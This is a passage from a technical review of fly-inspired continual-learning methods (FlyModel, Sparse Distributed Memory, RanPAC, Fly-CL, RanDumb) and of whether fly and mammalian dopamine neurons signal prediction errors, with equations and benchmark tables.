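A rule that only adds up examples ends with weights proportional to the average code of each class, and Shen and colleagues prove that the FlyModel's weights converge to this average times a constant. To say when averages classify correctly, they define a separation condition. For any input $x_0$ from class $j$ and any other class $j'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \pi_j}[x_0 \cdot X] \;\ge\; \gamma + \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \pi_{j'}}[x_0 \cdot X'],$$

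where $\pi_j$ is the distribution of inputs in class $j$, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over that distribution, and $\gamma$ is a positive number. In words, an input must overlap more with its own class, on average, than with any other class, and by at least $\gamma$. Since the overlap with the average equals the average overlap, choosing the class whose average overlaps most with the input then gives the right answer every time. Small errors in the averages do no harm if they are small relative to $\gamma$.

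An average doesn't depend on the order of the examples, which is why this kind of learner copes so well with classes that arrive one at a time. With $\alpha = 0$, though, the weights are a running sum. The constant relating that sum to the average is the same for every class only if the classes have about the same number of examples, as they do in both tests. A class with ten times as many examples would have an unfair advantage, like the rival output that had learned 20 odours.

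The separation condition is demanding, and raw inputs may well fail it. Sparse coding helps by making moderately similar inputs less similar. Let the similarity $s$ of two inputs be the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for unrelated inputs and 1 for inputs that point in the same direction. Suppose also that the expansion is random with normally distributed weights, which are easier to analyse than the fly's zeros and ones. The two inputs then share a fraction of roughly $f(s) = p^{\,1-s}$ of their active units, where $p$ is the share of units that stay active.

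| Similarity of the inputs | Shared active units, 5% active | Shared active units, 1% active |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 63% |

Shen and colleagues use this function in their theorem. Suppose the data consist of typical inputs, or prototypes, where no two prototypes have a similarity above $\xi$ and each class contains at most $N_o$ of them. After sparse coding, the classes satisfy the separation condition with $\gamma = 1/N_o - f(\xi)$. This holds even when the classes are arbitrary mixtures of prototypes that no straight boundary could separate in the original space.

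This guarantee is limited to classes with few prototypes. With 5% of units active and similarities up to 0.5, $f(\xi)$ is 0.22, so $\gamma$ is positive only if each class has at most four prototypes. With 1% active, the limit rises to nine. The theorem covers the worst case, and results on a real dataset could be better, but more variety within a class still calls for a sparser code.

### The comparison with plain class averages

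If the FlyModel's weights are class averages, the obvious comparison is with a learner that averages the original 84 or 512 features for each class and assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average, or prototype. Like the FlyModel, this learner is unaffected by the order of the classes and never overwrites one with another, but it needs no random expansion. Shen and colleagues do not list it among their comparison methods. They note that the FlyModel resembles iCaRL, an earlier method that averages a few stored examples of each class, but they did not test against that either.

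The dense version with partial freezing is close to this control but cannot replace it, because it compares raw totals, and a class with large weights overall can score highest for almost any image. A classifier that measures distance to each average corrects for size, which might recover much of what the dense version lost. The experiments support the claim that the FlyModel forgets less than three gradient-trained methods, but they do not show how much of its advantage comes from the fly's sparse expansion and how much from averaging fixed features, which many simple methods do.

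### Sparse Distributed Memory

Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory, a theory of human memory from 1988, has much the same design but was derived differently. Each unit has an address, a point in the same space as the inputs. To store an item, the memory activates every unit whose address is close to the item and adds the item's content to each of them. To recall, it activates the units near a query and sums their contents. Each unit holds many items added together, but the items closest to the query share the most units with it, so they dominate the sum.

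In the FlyModel, a hidden unit's random connections act as its address and its output weights as its content. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, point out that the FlyModel "unknowingly implements" a variant of Kanerva's memory. Their own version trains the addresses with gradient steps instead of leaving them random. Only its $k$ most active units, usually 10, respond to an input. It uses only positive weights, scales all inputs and addresses to the same length, and has no bias terms, the constants that make a unit more or less active whatever the input.

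They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photograph, in the class-incremental setting with two classes per task. A fixed network trained on ImageNet first reduced each image to 256 features. The gradient-trained networks made 2,000 passes through each task, to encourage forgetting, while the FlyModel made its usual single pass. The scores are for 10,000 hidden units.

| Method | Final accuracy |
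|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.21 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.65 |
| Sparse Distributed Memory network | 0.71 |
| FlyModel | 0.82 |
| Sparse Distributed Memory network with elastic weight consolidation | 0.86 |
| Joint training | 0.93 |

This is useful independent evidence for the FlyModel, since a different group tested it on different data against carefully tuned baselines. They adjusted the outputs of elastic weight consolidation to keep its gradients from vanishing, which helps explain why it reached 0.65 in a setting where other studies found almost complete forgetting. The results also count slightly against the idea that learned addresses are better. The best trained network tied with the FlyModel at 0.70 when both had 1,000 units, but the FlyModel, with its random addresses, did clearly better at 10,000. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the FlyModel benefits from its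 fixed first layer and from connections so sparse that different units respond to different inputs.

Their ablations show that sparse activity alone is not enough. The network with 1,000 units and $k = 10$ reached an accuracy of 0.63. When they removed the scaling to equal length, or added bias terms to either layer, accuracy fell to 0.20, the score for remembering only the last task. Without the scaling, or with bias terms in the hidden layer, the same few units were active for almost every input, so each new task overwrote what they had learned. Bias terms in the output layer let the network favour the newest classes regardless of the image.

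The training method mattered nearly as much. Adam, a widely used version of gradient training, moves each weight according to a running average of its past gradients. It therefore keeps changing the weights of units that are no longer active, which defeats the purpose of a sparse code. Accuracy with Adam was 0.23.

### Tests on real odours

Spi-Fly, the 2026 algorithm with 1,000 hidden units, is a smaller relative of the FlyModel, and Yang Shen worked on both. Its developers tested it on two sets of experimental odour data, which suit a model of smell better than image features do. OIST reports that it was the best of the methods compared at learning an odour from a few samples, and that it was good at learning new odours without forgetting earlier ones. The few-sample result might be expected from a rule that strengthens connections directly, since even a few examples give a usable average.

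Spi-Fly did not match the best conventional classifiers overall. Its developers have also not yet established how well it works on mixtures of smells, a serious gap for an artificial nose because smells outside the laboratory are usually mixed. Its main attraction may be that it is designed for low-energy chips that imitate nerve cells, where memory is scarce and data arrive over time.

### What the sparse code costs

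Sparse codes need many units. For the 20-class test, class averages of the original features would take 84 × 20 = 1,680 numbers, while the FlyModel has 64,000 output weights and another 32,000 fixed connections. For CIFAR-100, it has 20,000 hidden units and two million output weights. Using ten times as many units raised the FlyModel's accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test from 0.70 to 0.82. Training still takes little computation because each example changes few weights, and the FlyModel stores no old data.

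A very sparse code also throws away information. Bricken and colleagues found that activating more units generally improved accuracy in ordinary training on ImageNet but worsened continual learning. When they trained a whole image network on CIFAR-10 with a sparse layer at the end, it matched an ordinary network only if at least 250 units were active. On a small-image version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even 2,500 active units out of 10,000 were too few.

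Separating codes can also prevent useful generalisation. If two inputs share no active units, nothing learned about one carries over to the other. Flies seem to need both to discriminate and to generalise, and Modi, Rajagopalan and colleagues studied how they do this in *Flexible specificity of memory in Drosophila depends on a comparison between choices* (2023). The experiments used two chemically similar odours, pentyl acetate and butyl acetate, whose Kenyon cell patterns overlap heavily, and a third, ethyl lactate, whose pattern is distinct. After training with one of the similar odours, flies could tell it from the other. When they chose between the untrained similar odour and ethyl lactate, they treated the similar odour like the one they had learned about.

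In one compartment, the output neuron responded alike to two similar odours when they came in separate pulses, but clearly differently when one immediately followed the other. The Kenyon cell patterns showed no such switch, so their overlap cannot explain the change by itself. Modi and colleagues conclude that flies generalise by default and become more precise when they can compare two odours close together in time. The FlyModel cannot adjust in this way, because its code fixes how far learning spreads from one input to another. Its designer has to choose the balance between generalisation and precision in advance.

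When $\alpha = 0$, the FlyModel's weights can only grow. Shen and colleagues found that most weights stayed below the maximum even after thousands of training steps, because most hidden units are silent for most classes, but more would reach the maximum with long enough training. A small positive $\alpha$ prevents this by shrinking every weight at every step, which would also make the model gradually forget classes that have not appeared for a long time. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, for example, a class would lose about 63% of its weight over 10,000 examples of other classes.

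Learning each class separately also means that learning new classes cannot improve performance on earlier ones. On CIFAR-100, Shen and colleagues found that gradient episodic memory got slightly better at some tasks as it learned others. The FlyModel cannot improve this way because it never changes a class's weights after learning that class.

The largest limitation is that both models depend on good features from elsewhere, because neither learns its features while it learns new classes. The FlyModel's first layer is random and fixed, so it can only rearrange what its inputs already contain. Bricken and colleagues train their first layer, but its inputs must stay the same. If the inputs drift, many units permanently stop responding, leaving fewer to share the new learning. This happened when they trained the sparse layer together with the image network that feeds it, and the system failed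 at continual learning.

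## Does the fly's circuit improve large pretrained networks?

The best features for a classifier like the FlyModel now come from large networks trained on millions of images. Many continual learning methods therefore use such a network as a fixed "pretrained backbone" and train only a light classifier on its output. A common choice is ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 84 million weights that turns each image into 768 features. Because the backbone's weights never change, any forgetting has to happen in the classifier.

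Frozen backbones remain competitive. *TAP* (2026) freezes both halves of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and reports the best average accuracy over nine datasets among the methods compared. On two of those datasets, its final accuracy was also 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points higher than that of the best of three methods that store 20 old images per class. Other methods train small additions to the backbone. One is Fly-GCL, the compartment-based method in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning*.

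### Why class averages are not enough

The simplest classifier for frozen features assigns each new image to the class whose average feature vector, or prototype, points in the direction most similar to the image's own vector. However, much of what pretrained features encode is common to all classes, so the prototypes can point in nearly the same direction.

Suppose each image has two features. The first varies a lot but is unrelated to the class, with values of 2, 2 and 14 in the three training images of each class. The second is 1 for class A and 0 for class B. The prototypes are then (6, 1) and (6, 0). The third image of class A, (14, 1), has a cosine similarity of 0.9956 to its own prototype and 0.9975 to class B's, so the classifier assigns it to class B because the first feature outweighs the second.

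*RanPAC* (McDonnell, Gong and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in ImageNet-R, a 200-class set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The average correlation between prototypes was more than twice that for the photographs in standard ImageNet. Removing most of this correlation raised accuracy on the training images from 64% to 75%.

The correction comes from ridge regression. This method looks for weights that give each training image a score close to 1 for its own class and close to 0 for every other class, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. It needs only two running sums over the images:

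$$G = \sum h h^\top, \qquad S = \sum h y^\top, \qquad C = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} S.$$

$h$ is an image's feature vector, and $y$ is a list with a 1 for the image's class and 0 elsewhere. $S$ holds the sum of the feature vectors in each class, and $G$ records how strongly each pair of features occurs together. $C$ contains the classifier's weights.

In the example, the class totals are (18, 3) and (18, 0), and

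$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 408 & 18 \\ 18 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are (0, 1) for class A and (0.06, −0.36) for class B. The image (14, 1) now scores 1 for A and 0.48 for B, and these weights also classify the other five images correctly.

Sums do not depend on the order of their terms, so for a given $\lambda$ the classifier is exactly the one that ridge regression would find with all the data at once, even if the learner discards every image after use. The classifier can also separate classes that never appear together in training. If class A came first and its images are gone, $G$ still contains their contribution, which gives class B its negative weight on the second feature. The FlyModel has no such correction, since its weights correspond to $S$ alone.

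### RanPAC, a strong method with no fly in it

RanPAC, the method of McDonnell and colleagues, expands the features to 10,000 values by multiplying them by a fixed, dense random matrix. It then replaces the negative values with zero and applies ridge regression to the result. When the negative values were kept, accuracy was no better than with the original features, because a linear expansion followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier. *AnaCP* (2025) compares the random layer to a kernel function, which lets a linear method take account of combinations of features.

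RanPAC also adapts the backbone slightly by training a small number of extra weights on the first task and then freezing them. Ablations show how much each part of the method adds to final accuracy on CIFAR-100, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and a set of 196 car models.

| Classifier on frozen features | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 83.4% | 85.1% | 37.7% |
| Ridge regression | 87.0% | 86.8% | 62.2% |
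| Random expansion and ridge regression | 89.0% | 88.7% | 66.0% |
| The same, after adapting to the first task | 92.2% | 90.3% | 77.5% |

Random expansion adds two to four points, while ridge regression alone adds more than 24 on the cars. Any fly-inspired method that uses ridge regression therefore starts with a large advantage over class averages, and this advantage does not come from sparse codes.

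### Fly-CL, step by step

Zou, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Fly-CL*, combine ridge regression with a version of the fly's expansion. These are the steps, with the default sizes for ViT-B/16:

1. Scale the image's pixels to a suitable range and extract the 768 features, $v$.
2. Compute $Wv$, where $W$ is a fixed random matrix with 10,000 rows. Each row has 300 non-zero weights, drawn from a normal distribution.
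3. Keep the 3,000 values furthest from zero and set the rest to zero. This gives $h$.
4. Add the new task's images to $G$ and $S$.
5. Choose $\lambda$ from the new task's data and solve for $C$.
6. Assign a test image to the class with the highest score.

The next table compares Fly-CL with RanPAC. Accuracy is averaged over all stages of learning, which makes it higher than final accuracy because early stages have fewer classes. Training times are in seconds per task, measured after feature extraction. VTAB is a varied collection of images, here with 50 classes.

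| Dataset | RanPAC accuracy | Fly-CL accuracy | RanPAC time | Fly-CL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94.21% | 93.89% | 84.4 s | 5.4 s |
| CUB-200 | 92.67% | 93.84% | 33.8 s | 0.35 s |
| VTAB | 94.16% | 96.54% | 61.4 s | 0.34 s |

Fly-CL is about 16 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and 97 times as fast on CUB-200. Feature extraction takes up most of its remaining time, so the whole training process is only about five times as fast on CIFAR-100 and nine times as fast on CUB-200. That speedup is still useful for a device that has to learn new classes quickly.

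The differences in accuracy are harder to interpret. On CUB-200, Fly-CL's final accuracy was 89.97%, against 88.95% for RanPAC in the same experiments, but McDonnell and colleagues had reported 90.3% for RanPAC in their own experiments. The set-ups differ, so a one-point lead could easily come from details of the set-up. Changing only the pixel scaling moved Fly-CL's accuracy on CIFAR-100 between 87.87% and 93.89%. The backbone matters even more. With ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, Fly-CL reached 80.25% on CUB-200 instead of 93.84%.

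Fly-CL's backward transfer was about −3.8 points on both CIFAR-100 and CUB-200. As with the FlyModel, accuracy on old classes falls mainly because new classes compete with them, not because of forgetting, since $G$ and $S$ lose no information when new classes arrive. The same competition would occur in a ridge classifier trained on all the classes at once.

### Where the saved time comes from

Zou and colleagues timed Fly-CL against a plain version of the same method on CUB-200, so their results can separate out the time saved by the fly's circuit.

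| Step | Plain version | Fly-CL | Source of the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 0.22 s | 0.08 s | Sparse wiring |
| Choosing $\lambda$ | 7.34 s | 0.14 s | Statistical shortcut |
| Solving for the weights | 0.20 s | 0.10 s | Faster matrix method |
| Scoring the classes | 0.21 s | 0.08 s | Fewer active units |

The four steps together save 7.57 seconds, and the choice of $\lambda$ accounts for 7.20 of them, or 95%. Sparse wiring and sparse activity, the two savings that come from the fly, account for less than 4%.

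The shortcut is generalised cross-validation, a technique from 1979. Ordinary cross-validation sets some data aside, solves for the weights with each candidate $\lambda$, and keeps the candidate that does best on the data set aside. With 10,000 units, each solution takes on the order of 10,000³ operations. Generalised cross-validation estimates the result from the training data alone:

$$\text{GCV}(\lambda) = \frac{\lVert Y - \hat{Y}(\lambda)\rVert^2}{n\,\bigl(1 - \text{df}(\lambda)/n\bigr)^2}.$$

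The numerator is the squared error on the task's $n$ training images. The term $\text{df}(\lambda)$ measures how flexible the fit is, so the denominator penalises a classifier that fits its training data well only because it is flexible. One decomposition of the data is enough to evaluate every candidate. For a CUB-200 task, which has about 940 training images, the decomposition takes roughly 940² × 10,000 operations, about a hundredth of the computation needed to try a single candidate the ordinary way.

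Even the plain version took only about 8 seconds, compared with 33.8 for RanPAC. Zou and colleagues attribute RanPAC's slowness to its adaptation on the first task and its explicit cross-validation, neither of which has to do with how the random layer is wired.

A third method, *LoRanPAC* (Peng, Agterberg and colleagues, 2024), keeps RanPAC's dense random layer and widens it to 100,000 units. Many of these units carry nearly the same information, which makes the equations for the weights numerically unstable. LoRanPAC therefore discards the weakest directions in the data before solving the equations. At equal width, it can be up to 1,000 times as fast as RanPAC, without the fly's sparse wiring or competition between units.

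Peng and colleagues also show that RanPAC's choice of $\lambda$ is unreliable. Without adaptation to the first task, RanPAC reached 71.4% on the cars when they arrived ten classes at a time, but only 58.0% when they arrived five at a time. LoRanPAC scored 74.4% and 74.2%. The final $G$ and $S$ contain the same images either way, so RanPAC's drop in accuracy must come from the penalty. Peng and colleagues explain that cross-validation can choose $\lambda$ badly when a task has few images. Part of Fly-CL's advantage in accuracy may therefore also come from a better choice of $\lambda$.

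### How much of the fly is left in Fly-CL?

Fly-CL keeps 30% of its units active, compared with about 5% of Kenyon cells in the fly. Each unit samples 300 of 768 features (39%), while a Kenyon cell samples about 12% of the input types. Fly-CL also keeps large negative values, which have no equivalent in a Kenyon cell because it either fires or stays silent. On CUB-200, accuracy rose steadily as each unit received more inputs, so sparse wiring saves computation but does not improve the code.

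The case for sparse activity is stronger. According to Zou and colleagues, accuracy peaks at an intermediate number of active units, because keeping too few loses information while keeping too many lets in noise. Accuracy stays close to its peak over a wide range, so the exact number hardly matters. They also prove that sparse wiring is unlikely to destroy information and that silencing the weaker units can reduce performance only by a limited amount, but neither proof shows that sparseness improves performance.

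Fly-CL's main ablation removes the whole random layer at once. It shows that the layer is useful, as RanPAC's did, but not whether a sparse layer beats a dense one. The comparison on ResNet-50 is the closest to a direct test. RanPAC ran without its adaptation step there, and Fly-CL scored 1.2 to 1.9 points higher. Some of that gain may come from selecting the strongest units, but the two methods also chose $\lambda$ differently.

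A later paper, *Variance Restoration over Covariance Rank* (2026), adopts the fly-like layer, starting from the same sequence of sparse random projection, selection of the strongest units and cumulative ridge regression. Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) move away from the layer's unguided randomness in *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection*. They draw random units in small batches and keep a batch only if it sufficiently reduces the error left on the first task. They aim for a smaller layer whose units overlap less, which also makes the ridge solution more stable. Heming Zou, one of the two lead researchers, also led the work on Fly-CL.

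### A synaptic rule that reaches the ridge solution

Ridge regression seems an unlikely model of a synapse. With 10,000 units, $G$ has 100 million entries, and solving for the weights uses all of them at once. Zou and colleagues answer this objection with a rule that uses only information available at each synapse, plus a teaching signal:

$$\Delta C = \eta\,\bigl(h y^\top - h \hat{y}^\top - \lambda C\bigr).$$

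The first term is Hebbian, meaning it strengthens a synapse when its input unit and the correct output are active together. The second weakens the synapse in proportion to the output's current response, $\hat{y} = C^\top h$. The third makes every weight decay slowly.

To find where the rule settles, average it over the data. Let $S$ and $G$ now stand for the averages of $hy^\top$ and $hh^\top$. Since $h\hat{y}^\top = hh^\top C$, the average change is

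$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta C] = \eta\,\bigl(S - GC - \lambda C\bigr).$$

This is zero when $(G + \lambda I)\,C = S$, which is the ridge equation. So a circuit could in principle reach the ridge solution without storing $G$.

However, the argument assumes that the averages cover all the classes throughout learning, which is not the case in continual learning. Apart from the decay term, the local rule is an ordinary gradient step on the squared error, the same kind of step that made the two-input unit forget task A after training on task B. That unit ended with the weights (0, 0.5). Adding up the statistics of both tasks and solving the ridge equation with $\lambda = 0$ gives (0, 1), which is right for both. The stored sums protect against forgetting, and the local rule doesn't keep them. Fly-CL solves the equation directly instead of using the local rule.

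The rule also fits poorly with the FlyModel, in which weakening the wrong outputs made forgetting worse. The derivation shows that Hebbian learning and ridge regression reach the same end point if the data keep coming back in a balanced mix, but it is not evidence that the fly's output synapses perform ridge regression.

### When random features beat learned ones

In *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) tested a fixed random layer in a harder setting, without a pretrained backbone. Their method, RanDumb, turns raw pixels into 25,000 random features, each the cosine or sine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. It then corrects for correlations between the features, much as ridge regression does, and assigns each image to the class with the nearest average. It processes the training images one at a time, each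 only once, and stores none of them.

They compared it with deep networks that learn their features as the classes arrive. In the results below, each class was a separate task.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanDumb | 98.3% | 55.6% | 28.6% |
| VAE-GC, with learned features | 84.0% | 42.7% | 19.7% |
| PEC, the strongest rival | 92.3% | 58.9% | 26.5% |
| RanDumb without random features | 88.0% | 41.6% | 19.0% |
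| RanDumb with RanPAC's kind of features | 95.2% | 48.8% | 23.1% |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3% | 74.2% | 33.0% |

RanDumb beat VAE-GC by 9 to 14 points on these datasets and lost to PEC only on CIFAR-10. It matched joint training on MNIST. These results support one part of the fly's design, a wide random layer that never learns, but RanDumb has neither sparse wiring nor sparse activity. Its accuracy also depends heavily on correcting for correlations, without which it fell from 28.6% to 12.0% on CIFAR-100.

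The comparison reflects the weakness of the competing methods as much as the strength of random features. A deep network is unlikely to learn good features from a single pass with few or no stored images. When methods could store 1,000 images, one competing method reached 61.2% on CIFAR-10, against RanDumb's 55.6%. Prabhu and colleagues limit their conclusion to single-pass learning with little storage, and they do not recommend RanDumb for practical use.

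They also tried frozen ViT-B/16 features, this time without the random layer. With mostly one class per task, this simpler classifier scored 86.8% on CIFAR-100, 88.5% on CUB-200 and 67.1% on the cars, compared with 89.4%, 89.6% and 57.3% for an improved version of RanPAC. So once the features are good, a random expansion of any kind sometimes helps but isn't always necessary.

### Where a very sparse code does help

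The best evidence for adding the fly's sparse code to a pretrained network comes from Zou, Zang and Ji (2025), *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*. They inserted a random Kenyon cell layer, with 30,000 units and 40 inputs per unit, between a frozen ViT-B/16 and the outputs. They trained the output weights with gradient steps rather than ridge regression. They call this plug-in the Fly Model, which is different from Shen and colleagues' FlyModel.

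They compared it with the same backbone trained the same way but without the Kenyon cell layer. With plain gradient training, the layer raised accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR-100, 25 on CUB-200 and 7 on VTAB. With synaptic intelligence, a method that protects weights important to earlier tasks, the gains were 8, 15 and 5 points. The layer also helped the protected networks learn new tasks, which this protection tends to make harder.

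On CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, these gains are much larger than the roughly two points that random expansion added to ridge regression in RanPAC's ablations without first-task adaptation. But the control does not account for the added layer's size, which increases the number of trainable output weights for CIFAR-100 from 76,800 to three million. Testing a dense random layer of the same width would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

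Simulated odours provide some evidence that sparseness matters too. In a model with 50 inputs and 2,000 Kenyon cells, forgetting increased significantly as more cells became active, while a code that was too sparse made new odours harder to learn. Accuracy was highest with 1% of cells active, fewer than the fly's 5%. The benefit of expansion levelled off at about the fly's ratio of 40, but the best number of inputs per cell was around 25, compared with the fly's six. The researchers suggest that the fly has fewer connections because they use energy and take up space.

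The two methods from this group use very different codes:

| | Fly | Fly-CL | Plug-in Fly Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 40 times | 13 times | 39 times |
| Share of inputs per unit | 12% | 39% | 5% |
| Active units | 5% | 30% | 0.1–0.5% |
| How the output weights change | Local weakening | Ridge regression | Gradient steps |

On CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, Fly-CL's share of active units is 300 times that of the Fly Model, probably because the two methods learn their output weights differently. The Fly Model uses gradient steps, and its very sparse code limits the damage they do to old classes. Fly-CL uses ridge regression on stored sums, which overwrites nothing, so its code only has to make the classes easy to separate, and a fairly dense code does that well.

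## What does dopamine tell a synapse, and does that prevent forgetting?

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the FlyModel never weakened a synapse, whereas the local rule behind Fly-CL weakens synapses whenever an output responds too strongly. Which is closer to a real fly depends on what the fly's dopamine neurons signal. Dopamine might act only as a gate that determines where and when synapses can change, or it might also carry an error that determines how much they change and in which direction. This matters for forgetting because a gate limits how many synapses change, while correcting an error can alter synapses that an older memory still depends on.

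### A gate and an error

Take a synapse of strength $w_{ij}$ from Kenyon cell $i$, with activity $x_i$, onto output neuron $j$, with activity $y_j$. Under a three-factor rule, it changes only if both cells are active and dopamine is present:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, D_j\, x_i\, y_j,$$

where $D_j$ is the dopamine level in the compartment and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The fly's own rule seems to be simpler, because the output neuron doesn't need to fire:

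$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta\, D_j\, x_i.$$

*Beyond prediction error* (Webb, 2024), a review of 25 years of mushroom body models, calls rules of this kind "Kandelian", after the neuroscientist Eric Kandel. Many papers call them Hebbian, which is misleading because the output neuron's activity plays no part.

The order of events matters too. Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021), in *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, describe it with the rule

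$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt} = \bar{D}_j\,x_i - \bar{x}_i\,D_j,$$

where a bar marks a fading trace of recent activity. If the odour comes first, its trace is still high when dopamine arrives, and the second term weakens the synapse. If dopamine comes first, the first term strengthens it.

All these rules leave open what sets the dopamine level. In the simplest case it follows the punishment or reward itself. In the other case it follows the prediction error, the difference between the outcome received, $r$, and the outcome expected, $\hat{r}$:

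$$\delta = r - \hat{r}, \qquad \hat{r} = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,\delta\,x_i.$$

Psychologists know this as the Rescorla–Wagner model. Learning stops once the prediction is right, whereas a synapse with only a gate keeps changing at every pairing until it reaches its limit. If an expected reward doesn't arrive, $\delta$ is negative and the prediction falls.

Deep networks usually learn by backpropagation, which calculates a separate error for every unit in every layer. For a middle-layer unit $j$, that error is

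$$\delta_j = f'(a_j)\sum_k w_{jk}\,\delta_k,$$

where $a_j$ is the unit's total input, $f'$ is the slope of its response, and the sum runs over the units it feeds. The calculation needs the strength of every connection further along. A dopamine neuron, by contrast, releases much the same signal onto all the synapses in its compartment. The difference shrinks when only one layer learns. The prediction-error rule is then an ordinary gradient step, like Fly-CL's local rule, so a fly with fixed Kenyon cell wiring has no need to send errors back to earlier layers. It also means that an error signal in the fly would bring the same risk of forgetting as gradient training.

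### The finding in mammals

The prediction-error account of dopamine comes from recordings in monkeys. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that 55–80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted reward. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when that reward failed to arrive. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) count the similarity between dopamine signals and prediction errors among the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

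There is also causal evidence from experiments on an effect called blocking. If an animal has already learned that one cue predicts food, it learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, because it expects the food and so has no error to learn from. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during this procedure, and the rats did learn about the second cue.

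Even in mammals, dopamine does more than signal errors about reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also follows errors in predicting cues that have no value. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* describes an error signal in mice that tracks the animal's own actions and helps it repeat them, whether or not they bring a reward. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023) think that dopamine adjusts the speed of learning. In *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, they manipulated dopamine in mice and saw several effects that don't fit learning about value.

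*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* poses a more basic challenge. The amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the interval between rewards. Over a fixed period, they therefore learned the same amount however many pairings they experienced, whereas standard models predict that more pairings produce more learning. The debate is still open. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) reports on a newer mouse experiment that supports the standard account, using direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of natural rewards.

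### What fly dopamine neurons encode

*Learning with reinforcement prediction errors* (Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny, 2021) reported that evidence for prediction errors in the mushroom body was still indirect. The main evidence was that output neurons connect back to dopamine neurons, and these connections could carry a prediction. Many researchers assumed that fly dopamine neurons simply signal reward or punishment.

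That picture was too simple. In *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* (2024), Huang, Luo and colleagues recorded individual electrical spikes in more than 500 flies, using a protein whose fluorescence changes with a neuron's voltage. Earlier studies had mostly measured calcium and found that odours excite the dopamine neurons. The voltage recordings also showed when firing fell.

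Huang and colleagues studied five types of neuron in PPL1, the cluster that supplies the mushroom body's punishment signals. Electric shocks raised firing in three types, and sugar lowered it in four. In all but one type, odours that flies naturally avoid tended to raise firing, while attractive odours lowered it. These neurons therefore carry information about how good or bad something is even before any training.

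When an odour and a shock were presented together, the dopamine neuron of the α3 compartment responded with roughly the sum of its responses to each alone. An attractive odour reduced its response to the shock and a repulsive odour increased it. A simple prediction error would do the reverse, since a shock is more surprising after an odour that signals food than after one that signals danger. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding the responses discourages flies from learning contradictory associations, which may be unreliable in nature.

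Training also changed the dopamine signal. After three to six pairings of an attractive odour with shocks, the α3 dopamine neuron switched from firing less to firing more when the odour appeared, and the change faded within about an hour. This seems to happen because training weakens the γ1pedc output neuron's response to the odour, which reduces its inhibitory feedback to the α3 dopamine neuron. Blocking the output neuron's transmission prevented training from changing the dopamine neuron's response.

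Through this feedback, a learned odour can act as a punishment even without a shock. Huang and colleagues trained flies with attractive odours, then presented the odour again without a shock, which should weaken the memory if flies learn from prediction errors. Presentations two hours after training did weaken the trace in the α3 output neuron, but presentations ten minutes after training strengthened it. The researchers also fitted a model of the circuit to 86 measurements of firing rates, and the feedback connections that might have computed a prediction error had negligible strength in it. They conclude that prediction errors may not be the main driver of learning in their procedure.

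The clearest error signal in flies so far comes from a different group of dopamine neurons, called PPM3. Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026), in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*, found that during training with punishment, the activity of these neurons shifted from the punishment to the cue that predicted it. Their activity also dropped when an expected punishment did not arrive. This closely resembles the result in monkeys, but PPM3 is not one of the two clusters that supply the mushroom body's main teaching signals. The result shows that flies can compute prediction errors, but not that these errors control the synapses from Kenyon cells.

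*Dopaminergic neurons dynamically update sensory values during olfactory maneuver* (2023) reports that odours alone, without reward or punishment, can change the activity of output neurons through dopamine. The gate is therefore less strict than it first appears, and a fly may revise its odour memories while just following a smell.

### One neuron, several jobs

The fly larva has far fewer dopamine neurons than the adult, so researchers can activate them one at a time. Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (*Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, 2026) did this with three neurons known to support learning from punishment. Some larvae smelled an odour while one of these neurons was active, and others experienced the odour and the activation separately. A difference between the groups could mean that the first had learned to expect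 punishment, or that the second had learned that the odour was safe.

To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared each group with genetic controls, larvae that had the same training but lacked the light-sensitive protein in that neuron. Each neuron on its own produced only a safety memory. Activating DAN-f1 and DAN-g1 together produced both a safety memory and a punishment memory. For DAN-d1 and DAN-f1, the memory affected behaviour only if the researchers activated the same neuron again during the test. Several neurons also made the larvae slow down and bend more during activation. Dopamine can therefore affect movement and recall as well as learning.

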